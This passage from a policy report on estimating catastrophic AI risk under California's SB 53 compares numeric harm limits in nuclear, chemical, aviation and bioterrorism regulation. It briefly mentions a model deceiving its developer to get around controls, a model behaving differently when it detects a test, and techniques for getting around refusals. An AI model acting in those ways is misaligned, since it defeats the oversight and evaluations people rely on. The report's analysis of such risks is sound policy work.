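Correlation between failures can also change the chance of crossing a harm threshold without changing the expected loss. Suppose 100 companies each have a 1% chance per year of an AI failure that costs $20 million (invented figures). Their expected total loss is $20 million a year, whether or not the failures are connected. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing more than $1 billion in a year, which would take more than 50 failures, is practically zero. If all the companies rely on one model and fail together,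 there is a 1% chance each year of a single incident that costs $2 billion.

Analysts can add expected harms even when they are correlated, as long as they don't count the same loss twice. They can't simply add the probabilities of exceeding a harm threshold, because the probability for the total depends on which losses tend to occur together. SaferAI's simulation treats the factors within each scenario as largely independent, but analysts also need to know whether the scenarios are independent of each other. They can't determine this by testing a single model, because it depends on how many companies use the model and what they connect it to.

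### When a few losses dominate the average

Past cyberattacks show why average damage is hard to estimate. Verisk lists 12 cyber events between 1999 and 2017 that each cost at least $500 million and together cost about $119 billion. The two largest, Mydoom and Sobig, account for 63% of that total. The average loss is $9.9 billion, but the median is $3 billion. Without Mydoom and Sobig, the average falls to $4.4 billion. An analyst whose records began in 2005 would have only three of these events, none of which cost more than $10 billion.

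The same pattern appears within NotPetya, where two companies' claims made up more than 80% of the insured loss. In both cases, a researcher who missed only one or two losses could get the average badly wrong.

Even the largest losses are uncertain. Crosignani and colleagues call NotPetya the most damaging cyberattack in history, yet Verisk lists three earlier events with higher costs, presumably because the estimates cover different things. Estimates of extreme future losses vary even more. Chubb cites a US government range of $2.8 billion to $1 trillion for one systemic cyber event. The Geneva Association (2023), an insurance research body, cites a Lloyd's scenario of an attack on a payment system costing the world $3.5 trillion, and stresses that such figures are very uncertain.

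A fixed harm threshold avoids part of this problem. Eight of Verisk's 12 events cost more than $1 billion, and that count would be the same if Mydoom had cost $5 billion instead of $38 billion. The frequency of billion-dollar events is therefore easier to estimate from the record than their average cost. But Verisk's figures measure economic loss, not property damage, and five of the eight events happened before 2005. The record also can't show how often AI will contribute to such events.

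### Low risks across many models and years

A risk that looks small for one model can become large when there are many models. If each of n models has an independent chance p per year of contributing to a separate catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in T years is

1 − (1 − p)^(nT).

If 30 models each have an independent 0.1% chance per year of crossing the harm threshold, the chance that at least one does so within ten years is about 26%. The public's risk over a decade can therefore be much higher than the yearly risk each developer correctly reports.

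Real models aren't independent, since a company's successive models often share training methods and safeguards, and one technique for getting around refusals may work on several companies' products. If all 30 models always failed together, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years would be only about 1%, but if one happened, there would be 30 in the same year. The expected number over the decade is 0.3 whether the models fail independently or together. Adding up the models' marginal risks can also understate the total when an attacker could have succeeded with either of two models.

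SB 53 does not require anyone to calculate such a total. Its definition concerns the risk from one developer's activities with one model ("a frontier developer's" and "a frontier model"). From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services will publish aggregated information each year on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. This will combine reports from different companies, but it could leave out the 20 chemical attacks, because none would be catastrophic by itself.

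SaferAI proposes that regulators compare modelled risks with limits set in advance. This would also require deciding whether the limits apply to each model, each developer or the whole industry. If each model has its own limit, total risk can grow with every release. A limit for each developer would prevent a company from adding risk indefinitely through models that each pass. An industry-wide limit would come closest to what the public cares about, and it resembles the way insurers monitor their combined exposure across all policies.

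Wider limits also have problems. The working group whose advice shaped SB 53 warned against using a developer's size or other company-level properties to decide whom a law covers, because small companies, such as DeepSeek, can build risky models. That warning was about the scope of regulation, but it also applies to harm limits, since a limit on a few large companies wouldn't cap the total. An industry-wide limit would also have to be divided. If ten developers share a yearly limit of 1% equally, each gets about 0.1%, and an eleventh can enter the market only if the others give up some of their share or the total rises. Dividing the limit by number of users would favour the largest companies. Smaller shares are also harder to check, because an evaluation that can't distinguish a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk can't show that a developer has stayed within a 0.1% share.

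## How do other hazard regimes set numeric limits?

Regulators of chemical plants, nuclear reactors and aircraft have used numeric limits for decades, and they too had to assess disasters that had rarely or never happened. Some of these limits apply to forecasts, so an operator has to estimate the probability of an accident in advance. Others apply after an accident and need no such estimate, because officials can count the casualties or losses to decide who pays and which legal rules apply.

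SB 53 uses the same figures to define the risk that developers write about before a release and an incident that they must report afterwards.

### Britain's limit on accidents that kill 50 people

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, has a limit that comes remarkably close to California's casualty figure. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, guidance from 2001, treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than one in 5,000 per year. In the notation used earlier for risk thresholds, h is 50 deaths, T is one year and p is 0.0002. SB 53 has the h but neither of the others. (HSE also leaves out injuries, so its 50 is a somewhat worse accident than California's.)

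HSE also applies the limit to a "single major industrial activity", such as all the chemical plant that one company controls within a site boundary, a cross-country pipeline, or a railway line that carries dangerous goods. An operator therefore can't meet the limit by dividing a site into ten units and assessing each one alone. The limit doesn't cap the total risk across a country, though. If 500 such sites were all exactly at the limit, the country should expect one of these accidents every ten years.

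The figure comes from a decision about Canvey Island, on the Thames. In the years before the guidance, Parliament discussed reports on the danger that the island's industrial installations posed to the people living around them. After improvements to the site, ministers judged the remaining risk to be just tolerable, and HSE used that judgement as its benchmark for other sites. It plotted the risk as an FN curve, which shows how often accidents might kill N or more people, for each value of N. Each point on the curve is an exceedance frequency, and the 50-death criterion is one of them.

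HSE also limits each individual's risk of death, to one in 1,000 per year for workers and one in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. It regards a risk below about one in a million as broadly acceptable. If an accident has a one-in-5,000 chance per year of killing 50 people, and the victims could be anyone in a population of ten million, each person's risk is one in a billion per year. That is a thousandth of the broadly acceptable level, even though the accident itself is at the limit of what HSE tolerates. A cyberattack or an epidemic could also strike almost anybody, so individual limits would tend to miss the risks that the AI laws are about.

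The British limit is also weaker than it looks. HSE calls its criteria "merely guidelines" and warns that this limit may not be valid for very different hazards, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major chemical sites, records a policy of not enforcing risk reduction where the concern is purely societal, meaning the chance of many deaths at once rather than the danger to any one person. In the short term, operators are supposed to make cheaper improvements voluntarily. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, consultants who work with the criteria, also criticise them in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*.

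An AI law that borrowed HSE's frequency limit of 0.02% a year would at least make clear what a developer had to show, but compliance would be hard to check. In the first survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of the forecasts for a human-caused outbreak ran from 0.005% to 1% a year. At least a quarter of the respondents therefore put the risk below 0.02%, and at least another quarter put it at 50 or more times that figure. Their forecasts don't show whether any developer would meet the limit, because they concerned a much deadlier event than HSE's limit does and covered every human cause.

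### How a reactor study arrives at a probability

Applying HSE's criterion requires an estimate of how often a rare accident will happen. The method for making such estimates, probabilistic risk assessment, developed largely around nuclear power. Until the 1970s, American regulators assumed that certain severe reactor accidents would occur and required several layers of protection against them, without estimating the probability of a disaster.

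Analysts start with the events that could set off an accident, such as a burst pipe or a power cut, and estimate how often each one happens. An event tree then follows the consequences forwards, with a branch wherever a safety system might work or fail. For each system, a fault tree works backwards from the failure to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that would produce it. Let fᵢ be the yearly frequency of a starting event, and pᵢ the chance that every protection against it fails. The frequency of serious damage to the reactor's core is then

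f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + … + fₙpₙ.

In an invented example, a reactor has two backup pumps, and an event that could start an accident happens once in ten years. Each pump fails on one occasion in 100. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail on one occasion in 10,000, and the core is damaged about once in 100,000 years. But if one pump failure in ten has a cause that also disables the other pump, such as a flood or a mistake by a crew that services both, then both pumps fail on about one occasion in 1,000. The estimated frequency of core damage rises tenfold, to once in 10,000 years, even though each pump is as reliable as before.

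The analysis can continue from core damage to the release of radioactive material and then to the number of deaths. Each stage adds uncertainty because the results depend on how the molten core behaves, whether the containment building holds, and where people are. SaferAI's models of cyberattacks have a similar structure, but nuclear engineers can take many of their inputs from records of how often pumps and valves have failed.

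### From WASH-1400 to the safety goals

In October 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400), the first full assessment of this kind for American reactors. According to the study's press release, a person living near a plant had a one in five billion chance per year of being killed by a reactor accident, and nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to produce fatal accidents than other human activities.

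After a congressman raised doubts about the study, the NRC asked a group under Harold Lewis, a professor at UC Santa Barbara, to review it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the general method and called for better use of it, but they couldn't tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. They believed the study had greatly understated its margins of error, partly because it had too little data and partly because it couldn't quantify failures with a common cause, like the flood in the pump example. They also objected to the executive summary, which left readers with more confidence in the estimates than the study justified.

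The NRC accepted these findings in January 1979. Its policy statement (forwarded in Lewis, 1979) withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary, and the NRC no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable. Yet it supported wider use of the method and told its staff to use parts of the study where the data were adequate. A ranking of accident sequences can be useful even if the estimate of total risk is wrong. SaferAI's researchers give similar advice about their own figures.

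In February 1979, the NRC's chairman told Congress that the industry's safety record supported the agency's approach, according to a summary of *Testimony of Chairman Joseph M. Hendrie* (1979). By then, American commercial reactors had run for about 440 reactor-years. Even with no serious accidents, that record could only rule out a serious-accident rate above about one per 150 reactor-years, at 95% confidence.

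On 28 March 1979, an accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania badly damaged a reactor. One such accident in 440 reactor-years is a crude rate more than 20 times the benchmark that the NRC later adopted. But a single accident was compatible with long-run rates anywhere from about one in 80 to one in 17,000 per reactor-year, so it could not settle how safe the reactors were. The clean record before it could not settle that either.

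The accident did persuade the NRC to decide how safe reactors should be. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, an official NRC history from 2025, describes a first proposal from the agency's advisory committee in 1980, a draft in 1982 and a two-year trial that began in 1983. Under the final policy, issued in 1986, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden accidental death for an average person living within a mile of a plant. A similar objective limits cancer deaths among people living within ten miles.

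The best-known figure, one core damage event per 10,000 reactor-years, appeared in the 1982 and 1983 versions of the policy as a limit on large-scale core melts, but the NRC left it out of the 1986 policy. In June 1990, the commissioners brought it back as "a very useful subsidiary benchmark" for judging regulations that aim to prevent accidents. They also decided that such quantitative objectives should not be licensing requirements because the estimates were still too uncertain, even though the plants whose assessments they had reviewed all appeared to do better than the health objectives.

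Core damage is an intermediate condition between equipment failure and deaths. The NRC first proposed a limit on it because estimates of an accident's consequences were especially uncertain. AI developers set capability thresholds for a similar reason, since capabilities are easier to test than death tolls are to predict. But nuclear analysts can calculate, at least roughly, how many deaths near the plant a given rate of core damage would cause. For AI, getting from a capability to a number of deaths depends on the expert forecasts and pathway models described earlier.

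The NRC uses its safety goals mainly to judge whether its regulations are strict enough. It presumes that a plant is safe if it complies with the regulations, and inspectors check whether the plant follows rules about equipment and procedures, not whether it meets a probability limit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites this as an unusual case of a regulator using risk limits indirectly, and recommends something similar for AI.

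### Aircraft and rocket launches

Aviation has the strictest figure. Koessler and colleagues quote 1988 guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), under which a failure that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing" should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. The FAA has since replaced that guidance with *AC 25.1309-1B*, which covers how to calculate an average probability per flight hour. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) standardised the criteria for assessing the systems on large aeroplanes.

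The limit applies to each kind of failure separately. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the overall aim is less than one accident caused by the aircraft's systems per ten million flight hours. If a typical large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that total, or one per billion flight hours. Murray and colleagues convert this limit to one catastrophic event every 114,155 aircraft-years, assuming continuous flight and counting only one failure condition. For all 100 together, it would be one in about 1,140 years of continuous flight.

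No manufacturer could demonstrate such a rate by flying, because showing with 95% confidence that the true rate is below one in a billion per hour would take three billion hours without a failure. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the measured failure rates of components. If a crash requires two systems to fail in the same hour, and each fails once in 100,000 hours, the combined rate is one in ten billion per hour. As with the pumps, this calculation holds only if the failures are independent.

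The method doesn't extend to software, because programming errors don't occur at a known rate the way failures from wear do. Aviation regulators therefore expect a more rigorous development and checking process when a software error would have worse consequences, rather than asking manufacturers for the probability of an error. Aviation is the industry with the most demanding numeric limit, but it doesn't apply that limit to software, the component most like an AI model.

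Rocket launches have a different kind of limit. Under the FAA's licensing rules for commercial launches, the expected number of casualties among the general public must not exceed 0.0001 per launch, where a casualty is a death or serious injury. Because this is an average, a one-in-10,000 chance of injuring one person counts the same as a one-in-a-million chance of injuring 100. But a limit on the average does put a ceiling on the chance of a disaster. For any number of casualties H,

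P(H > 50) ≤ (expected casualties) / 51.

A launch that meets the limit can therefore have at most a one-in-510,000 chance of more than 50 casualties. A regulator that capped an AI model's expected casualties would get a similar ceiling on the chance of crossing SB 53's casualty threshold, if someone could estimate them. For a launch, the estimate uses the rocket's likely flight path, how it might break up, and how many people live below.

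| Limit | Harm or event | How likely it may be | Applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE, 2001 | Accident that kills 50 or more | One in 5,000 per year | One major industrial activity |
| NRC, 1986 | Sudden death of an average person within a mile | 0.1% of the risk from other accidents | One plant |
| NRC, 1990 | Core damage | One in 10,000 per year | One reactor |
| FAA, aircraft | Failure that prevents safe flight and landing | One in a billion per flight hour | Each failure condition |
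| FAA, launches | Deaths and serious injuries among the public | 0.0001 expected casualties | Each launch |
| SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | "Foreseeable and material" | A developer's activities with a frontier model |

### Counting the damage at Three Mile Island

The closest American precedent for SB 53's pairing of casualties with dollars is a test that the NRC applies after a nuclear accident. Under the Price-Anderson Act, which governs compensation for such accidents, the agency decides whether the accident was an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". If it was, victims don't have to prove that the plant's operator was negligent, but they still have to prove their losses and that the accident caused them.

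The test has two parts, and an accident has to meet both. There must have been a substantial release of radioactive material or substantial radiation beyond the site, and there must have been substantial damage to people or property there. eCFR's *Criterion II* (1968), the regulation on damage, offers three ways to meet the second part:

- five or more people die or go to hospital within 30 days, with clinical evidence of injury from the nuclear material
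- one person suffers at least $2.5 million in damage, or everyone together suffers at least $5 million
- at least 50 people each suffer $5,000 or more, and the total is at least $1 million.

The regulation also lists what counts as damage, including the cost of making property usable again, the loss of its use in the meantime, and money lost through protective measures such as an evacuation. SB 53 has no such list, so it is hard to say how much of the NotPetya loss would have counted.

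The NRC took about a year to apply this test to Three Mile Island. Its staff calculated the dose to a hypothetical person who was always where the radiation was highest during the accident, and even that dose was below the threshold. NRC (1980) put the highest dose to any real person at probably around 75 millirem. The whole-body threshold was 20 rem, more than 250 times as much. The accident therefore did not meet the first part of the test, although the commissioners agreed that it was extraordinary "in ordinary parlance".

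They made no finding on damage. NRC's *Criteria for an Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrence* (2000) reports no deaths or injuries from the accident, but more than $70 million in payments for damages and expenses, mostly because of the evacuation. That is more than 14 times the $5 million figure, so a test with only a dollar threshold would very likely have given the opposite answer.

The NRC proposed new criteria in 1985 because the existing ones had been difficult to apply. Medical tests for radiation injury were inconclusive, and losses such as lower property values were hard to estimate quickly. The proposed criteria would have relied on things that officials could count sooner, such as the number of people evacuated or out of work. In 2000, the agency decided that it could estimate losses in time after all, so it dropped the proposals and kept the old criteria. In the same decision, it rejected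 a petition for new criteria that it had received 21 years earlier from the advocacy group Public Citizen (*21 Years Later, Government Denies Three Mile Island Accident Was Extraordinary*, 2000). The dollar figures from 1968 were still in force in July 2026, with no adjustment for inflation.

The Three Mile Island accident happened at a known site with one operator and radiation monitors, and a federal panel studied the data, but the official answer still took a year. An incident involving an AI model may have none of those advantages, and SB 53 requires a report within 15 days.

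American terrorism insurance has simpler triggers. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, the Treasury can't certify an event as an act of terrorism unless insured losses exceed $5 million. Since 2020, the government has shared the cost only if insured losses from certified acts exceed $200 million in a calendar year. The law therefore counts harm both per event and per year, while SB 53 counts only single incidents. Neither threshold requires anyone to forecast an attack, because insurers add up their claims, which are already in dollars.

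### How regulators chose their numbers

Most forecast limits started as comparisons with risks that people already accept. HSE chose one in a million per year as its broadly acceptable level partly because using gas and electricity, or travelling by air, carries about that much risk or more. The NRC's 0.1% is a share of the risk from all other accidents, and the NRC also aims for nuclear power to be no more dangerous to society than rival ways of generating electricity. In 1980, the advisory committee estimated that pollution from a coal plant would kill between 10 and 200 people for every ten billion kilowatt-hours, and proposed that a nuclear plant should cause no more than ten delayed cancer deaths for the same output.

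A regulator can compare coal and nuclear plants by deaths per kilowatt-hour because both make electricity. The right comparison for a frontier model is much less obvious. A general-purpose model does thousands of jobs, and the people who benefit may live on a different continent from the people an attack would harm.

Regulators also consider cost. The NRC's 1983 trial policy valued safety improvements at $1,000 for each person-rem (a unit of total radiation exposure) they prevented. HSE is stricter about new housing near a chemical plant than about existing housing, because refusing planning permission costs much less than rebuilding a plant. It advises against most housing developments if the risk of death for a typical resident would exceed ten in a million per year, a tenth of its general limit for the public.

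Regulators also considered whether anyone could show that a limit was met. The NRC's advisory committee proposed a goal of one large-scale fuel melt per 10,000 reactor-years. It thought a much lower rate would be hard to demonstrate with great confidence, because earthquakes, sabotage and multiple failures complicate the analysis. It therefore wanted a separate limit on large releases after a melt, so that safety wouldn't depend on one very small number.

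None of these considerations produces a limit by itself. The advisory committee called setting the criteria a mainly social and political task, and ministers decided the Canvey Island benchmark. Sometimes public concern outweighs the numbers. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain introduced licences for adventure activity centres, although the historical risk of death was low. California's legislators likewise made a political choice when they chose the figure of 50 people, but they left no public record of what they compared it with.

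### What evidence frontier AI has

An operator can't prove that it meets a limit like HSE's just by running without accidents, because showing at the 95% level that the rate is below one in 5,000 per year would take about 15,000 accident-free years. Older industries instead rely on failure data, near misses, tests and designs that stay the same long enough to study.

There is little failure data for frontier AI. Murray and colleagues note that data on harm from AI systems are scarce, and a model has no component comparable to a pump with a known failure rate.

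Near misses are more promising. Nuclear operators report equipment failures that hurt nobody, and analysts use these reports to check how often the early steps of an accident occur. SB 53 requires a similar report when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. But the law covers stolen weights and loss of control only when they cause injury, which leaves out many events analysts could learn from.

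AI has an advantage over the older industries in testing. A developer can run a model 15,000 times in simulation, whereas nobody can test 15,000 reactors to meltdown. If none of the runs produces a dangerous failure, the true rate is probably below one in 5,000 runs. But a product with a million conversations a day could still have 200 such failures daily. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way when it detects a test.

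Frontier AI most clearly lacks stable designs. Experience with one aircraft is evidence about the next one off the production line because the two are nearly identical. New frontier models can arrive within weeks of one another, and better tools can make an unchanged model more capable, so a year of safe operation is weaker evidence about the next year than it would be for an aircraft.

All four kinds of evidence also work best for accidents. An attacker, unlike a faulty pump, might choose the moment when a failure would do the most damage. The NRC left sabotage out of its 1983 goals because it saw no basis for measuring the risk.

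## What happened when deliberate attacks were given probabilities?

In April 2004, about two decades after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission left sabotage out of its safety goals, a presidential directive called for regular assessments of the threat from biological weapons. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) delivered the first in January 2006, using a method of estimating risk that engineers had developed for nuclear reactors.

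Unlike reactor engineers, DHS had hardly any past cases to count, because mass-casualty biological attacks are rare. Attackers can also find out what the defenders are worried about, look at the defences, and try something else, whereas publishing a pump's failure rate doesn't change how often it fails.

### The 2006 bioterrorism assessment

DHS assessed the risk of a deliberate release for each of 28 biological agents. It grouped the agents by risk so that officials could look for gaps in the country's defences and decide where to spend money. To calculate the risk, DHS used a large event tree. The first stage was how often a terrorist group would start an attack, and the sixteenth was whether it would attack again. The stages in between included attackers' decisions and defenders' responses. Experts supplied the probabilities, and separate models estimated casualties.

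DHS presented the results as relative risks. If Rᵢ is the calculated risk from agent i, readers saw only

rᵢ = Rᵢ / K,

where K was a constant that DHS did not disclose. They could tell that one agent posed, say, ten times the risk of another, but not whether either risk was large. A reader could not have compared the results with a limit like HSE's one in 5,000 per year.

### What the reviewers objected to

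DHS asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to review the method. Its committee published *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* in September 2008, with 13 recommendations. The committee mainly objected that DHS had treated terrorists' decisions as random events with fixed probabilities. It thought the probability of an adversary's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input".

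Suppose an expert estimates a 70% chance that attackers will choose one target and a 30% chance that they will choose another. If the government then protects the first target, an event tree will still use the 70% figure until somebody asks the expert again. In a decision tree, the analyst instead enters what each option would achieve for the attackers, and the calculation selects the best one for them, so the predicted choice can change when the defences change.

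The review's chapter on alternatives, the National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, describes a decision tree, a game-theory model and an optimisation model. In the last of these, the government picks a set of defences d, and attackers who can see those defences pick the attack a that does the most damage. If D(d, a) is the expected damage after any emergency response, the government looks for

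the d that minimises (the largest D(d, a) over all a).

This is deliberately pessimistic. If the attackers care about something other than damage, the outcome for the defender should be no worse than the model predicts. The formula doesn't include the probability of an attack, so it can help a government choose defences, but it can't show whether to expect an attack once a decade or once in a thousand years.

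The committee also wanted DHS to delete the stage for the frequency of attacks, which it called "a distracting embellishment", and the stage for repeated attacks. It found mistakes in the calculation of the expected number of attacks, and argued that even with correct mathematics, a first attack would change every assumption in the tree. These are good reasons to delete the stages if the purpose is to compare defences. But checking a yearly risk threshold requires the frequency of attacks, because without it the tree gives only the chance of mass casualties once an attack happens.

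Several other recommendations concerned false precision. DHS had asked experts for a range of possible probabilities at each step, but the committee showed that using only the average of each range would not change the analysis. DHS's disease models also needed data that did not exist. The committee doubted that anyone could or needed to predict absolute risks precisely, but it thought decision-makers should at least see their rough size, which the undisclosed constant hid. It advised against using the assessment for decisions until DHS had corrected the problems.

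### How the department responded

Replying to a draft of the review, DHS (2008) accepted many of its suggestions but disputed its overall verdict. According to DHS, only one of the alleged mathematical errors was real, and it had not affected the results. A simpler parallel analysis by DHS had confirmed 75% to 80% of the priorities. DHS also argued that intelligence analysts had already considered terrorists' aims and decisions when they estimated the probabilities. That may be true, but estimates based on the defences of 2006 would not account for later changes in those defences.

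DHS's better argument was that the proposed alternatives assume attackers know which plan would do the most damage, when the US government itself couldn't always predict this after years of work on such models. A realistic model would need data on what attackers believe about the consequences, which DHS didn't have. This lack of data is a problem for both sides, since an analyst who doesn't know what attackers believe will also struggle to estimate what they will choose.

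In October 2008, DHS (2008) promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations. Officials later reported acting on 12 of the 13, according to *Biodefense* (2017), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. They had added models of how adversaries make some of their decisions, and had begun recording whether each expert's input came from official reporting or personal opinion. They still asked experts how confident they were in their probabilities, a practice the committee had wanted to simplify. GAO did not check whether the changes met the recommendations. The version GAO described drew on 15 volunteer experts.

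Planners made little documented use of the numbers. By 2012, DHS had spent at least $70 million on more than 20 assessments of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. GAO's *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risk Assessments* (2012) examined 12 response plans and found that the assessments had directly informed two. Officials said another seven had drawn on them for background, but couldn't document how. The other three hadn't used the assessments, and officials said that for two of those plans they hadn't known the assessments existed. DHS agreed to write guidance on when to use them, then put the work on hold indefinitely.

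The bioterrorism assessment had a clearer effect on research. GAO found that DHS's biodefence laboratory chose its projects mainly by looking for missing data that strongly affected the estimated consequences. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, accepted that the assessment might help with some decisions about responding to an attack, but objected that DHS had focused on capabilities and severe scenarios, with little attention to what was known about adversaries' intent. As a result, the assessment gave no indication of how worried the country should be about bioterrorism compared with other threats.

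### Brown and Cox against Ezell

The argument continued in academic journals, mostly between people who had been involved in the original dispute. Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt had polled other risk experts for DHS. Ezell and von Winterfeldt (2009), in *Probabilistic risk analysis and bioterrorism risk*, pointed to more than 30 years of use in fields such as industrial safety and medicine, while acknowledging that applying the method to terrorism was new and controversial. In 2010, they and three co-authors, including the manager of the DHS assessment, defended expected consequences as "a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk". The calculation is

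risk = P(attack) × P(success | attack) × consequences.

SaferAI's formula for yearly cyber damage has much the same form, with numbers of attackers and attempts in place of the first factor.

Gerald Brown, who had served on the review committee, and the risk consultant Louis Anthony Cox criticized this formula in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011). They start with an attacker who can read the defender's ranking of five possible attacks. If the attacker avoids the two ranked most likely and the two ranked least likely, the top-ranked attacks have no chance of happening. If the attacker instead chooses whichever attack the defender ranks as most likely to succeed, even a random ranking proves correct.

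Keeping the ranking secret doesn't solve the problem, because attackers do their own research. In another invented example from Brown and Cox, everyone knows that plan A has a 30% chance of working and plan B a 60% chance, and the attacker can try only one. The defender's best estimate of the attacker's choice depends on what the attacker can find out before choosing.

| What the attacker can learn beforehand | Tries A | Tries B | Tries neither | An attack succeeds |
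|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 0% | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| Whether B will work | 40% | 60% | 0% | 72% |
| Whether each will work | 30% | 42% | 28% | 72% |

Suppose that a successful attack kills a million people if the defender does nothing against that plan, 100,000 if the defender concentrates on it, and 200,000 if the defender splits the budget between both plans. In the first row, concentrating on B is best, with 60,000 expected deaths against 120,000 for splitting. In the second row, splitting is better, with 144,000 expected deaths against 180,000 for concentrating on B. A defender who doesn't know which row applies has no single correct probability, so Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence that limits the worst expected loss across all the rows.

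An attack is least likely in the last row, because the attacker sometimes gives up, but a successful attack is more likely there than in the first row.

The last example shows how past data can make the wrong type of attack look more dangerous. In an invented record of about 2,100 attacks, type A succeeded 46% of the time and type B only 11%, even though type B was easier for both elite and ordinary attackers. Elite attackers succeeded in 91% of their B attacks and 50% of their A attacks, and ordinary attackers in 10% and 5%. Type A had the higher overall rate because elite attackers nearly always used it, while ordinary attackers mostly used B. A defender who strengthened the defences against A could push attackers towards the method that worked better.

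Ezell and a co-author replied that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't prove that the alternatives would work on real problems. Brown and Cox answered in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts can't consider what they don't know, and that a single counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. They were right about counterexamples, but a counterexample doesn't show that the alternatives would work on real problems. The review committee had warned that each of its three alternatives might be inadequate alone, and that nobody yet knew how long the game-theory model would take to run at a realistic size.

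Brown and Cox also claimed that experts' predictions of political and military events tend to be slightly worse than random guesses. This is too sweeping, since superforecasters earned that name partly by predicting such events well. Brown and Cox's other evidence, which is more relevant to rare attacks, comes from a US military research programme that aimed to forecast political crises with 80% accuracy. Its evaluator found that a crude model could come close to that accuracy by relying largely on recent events, but would miss every new outbreak of conflict.

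The two sides agreed on more than their tone suggests. Ezell and colleagues had themselves described limitations of the method, and DHS accepted that other models could add something. The committee recommended decision models "in addition to using event trees" and thought probability theory was suited to the task. Brown and Cox concluded that the usefulness of probabilistic assessment "depends on how it is done". The two sides still disagreed about whether an expert's single probability for an attacker's choice is good enough to use in the calculation.

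### Specifying the attacker instead

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission specifies an attacker that a nuclear site must be able to withstand, known as a design-basis threat. Its *Design Basis Threat* (2007) covers power reactors and facilities that handle material usable in nuclear weapons. The public rule describes the attackers in general terms, and restricted documents give the details. Operators must defend against these attackers "with high assurance", but they don't have to estimate how often they will attack, and the rule sets no yearly limit on successful attacks.

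The Nuclear Regulatory Commission still has to decide how strong to assume the attackers are. It relies largely on intelligence, which it has reviewed regularly since 1979. During the 2007 rulemaking, some members of the public wanted plants to prepare for at least 19 attackers, the number who took part in the attacks of 11 September 2001. The commission disagreed, noting that one official report described four separate but coordinated hijackings, while the FBI counted a single act by four teams. The commission did use some numbers, since it mentions a "significant statistical analysis" behind the size of the attacking force.

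The specification also reflects a judgement about who should defend against which attacks. The commission chose threats that private guards "should reasonably have to defend" against, and left attacks from the air to airport and airline security. A site can therefore meet the rule and still be vulnerable to a stronger attacker. An inspector can check whether the site meets the rule, but can't derive a probability of mass deaths from the result.

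### Comparing risks in gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function experiments can make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful. The US government paused funding for some of them in 2014 and commissioned an analysis of their risks and benefits, which the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific completed in 2016. Gryphon assessed deliberate misuse separately from accidents and less quantitatively. For accidents, it relied mainly on comparisons between modified and natural pathogens. It judged the data on human error in laboratories too poor to predict robustly how often accidents would cause infections.

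Such comparisons can show which experiments need the most care, but they can't show how large the risk is. DHS's relative risks and the ratios from uplift studies have the same limitation.

### Attackers' choices and AI misuse

None of these disputes was about AI, but estimates of AI misuse also depend on attackers' choices. If a developer blocks its model from helping with one kind of attack, a pathway model of that attack will show the risk falling. But some attackers may switch to another kind, so the total risk may fall by less. An analyst would have to model several kinds of attack together to see this.

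AI could also weaken DHS's argument that terrorists can't tell which plan would do the most damage. An AI that helped them compare plans would make them more like the attackers in the committee's models. In the table above, the chance of success rises from 60% to 72% only because the attacker chooses better, not because either plan is carried out better. An uplift study that gives every participant the same task can't measure this effect. Anthropic's planning trials come closer to measuring it, because participants have to devise a scenario.

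Publishing the risk summaries that California requires creates another difficulty, because attackers can read them. If a summary showed that a model helped much more with one kind of attack than another, the summary could change which kind people tried.

Analysts have far more past cases of ordinary cybercrime than of mass-casualty attacks, but even a large record can mislead. In Brown and Cox's invented example, a defender who used a record of about 2,100 attacks to predict the effect of changing defences would have got it wrong. A new AI model changes what attackers can do, so attack rates from before its release may be a poor guide to the rates afterwards.

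## How do developers and regulators decide without a reliable number?

Frontier developers have to decide whether to release a model before researchers agree on how to estimate attackers' choices. They use the evidence they have, then publish a judgement of the risk. No developer appears to have published a probability that its model will contribute to an incident with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage in a risk report, an SB 53 framework or a system card (the document that accompanies a model's release). Developers instead describe the risk with a word such as "low" or a category such as OpenAI's "High".

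### What "low" means

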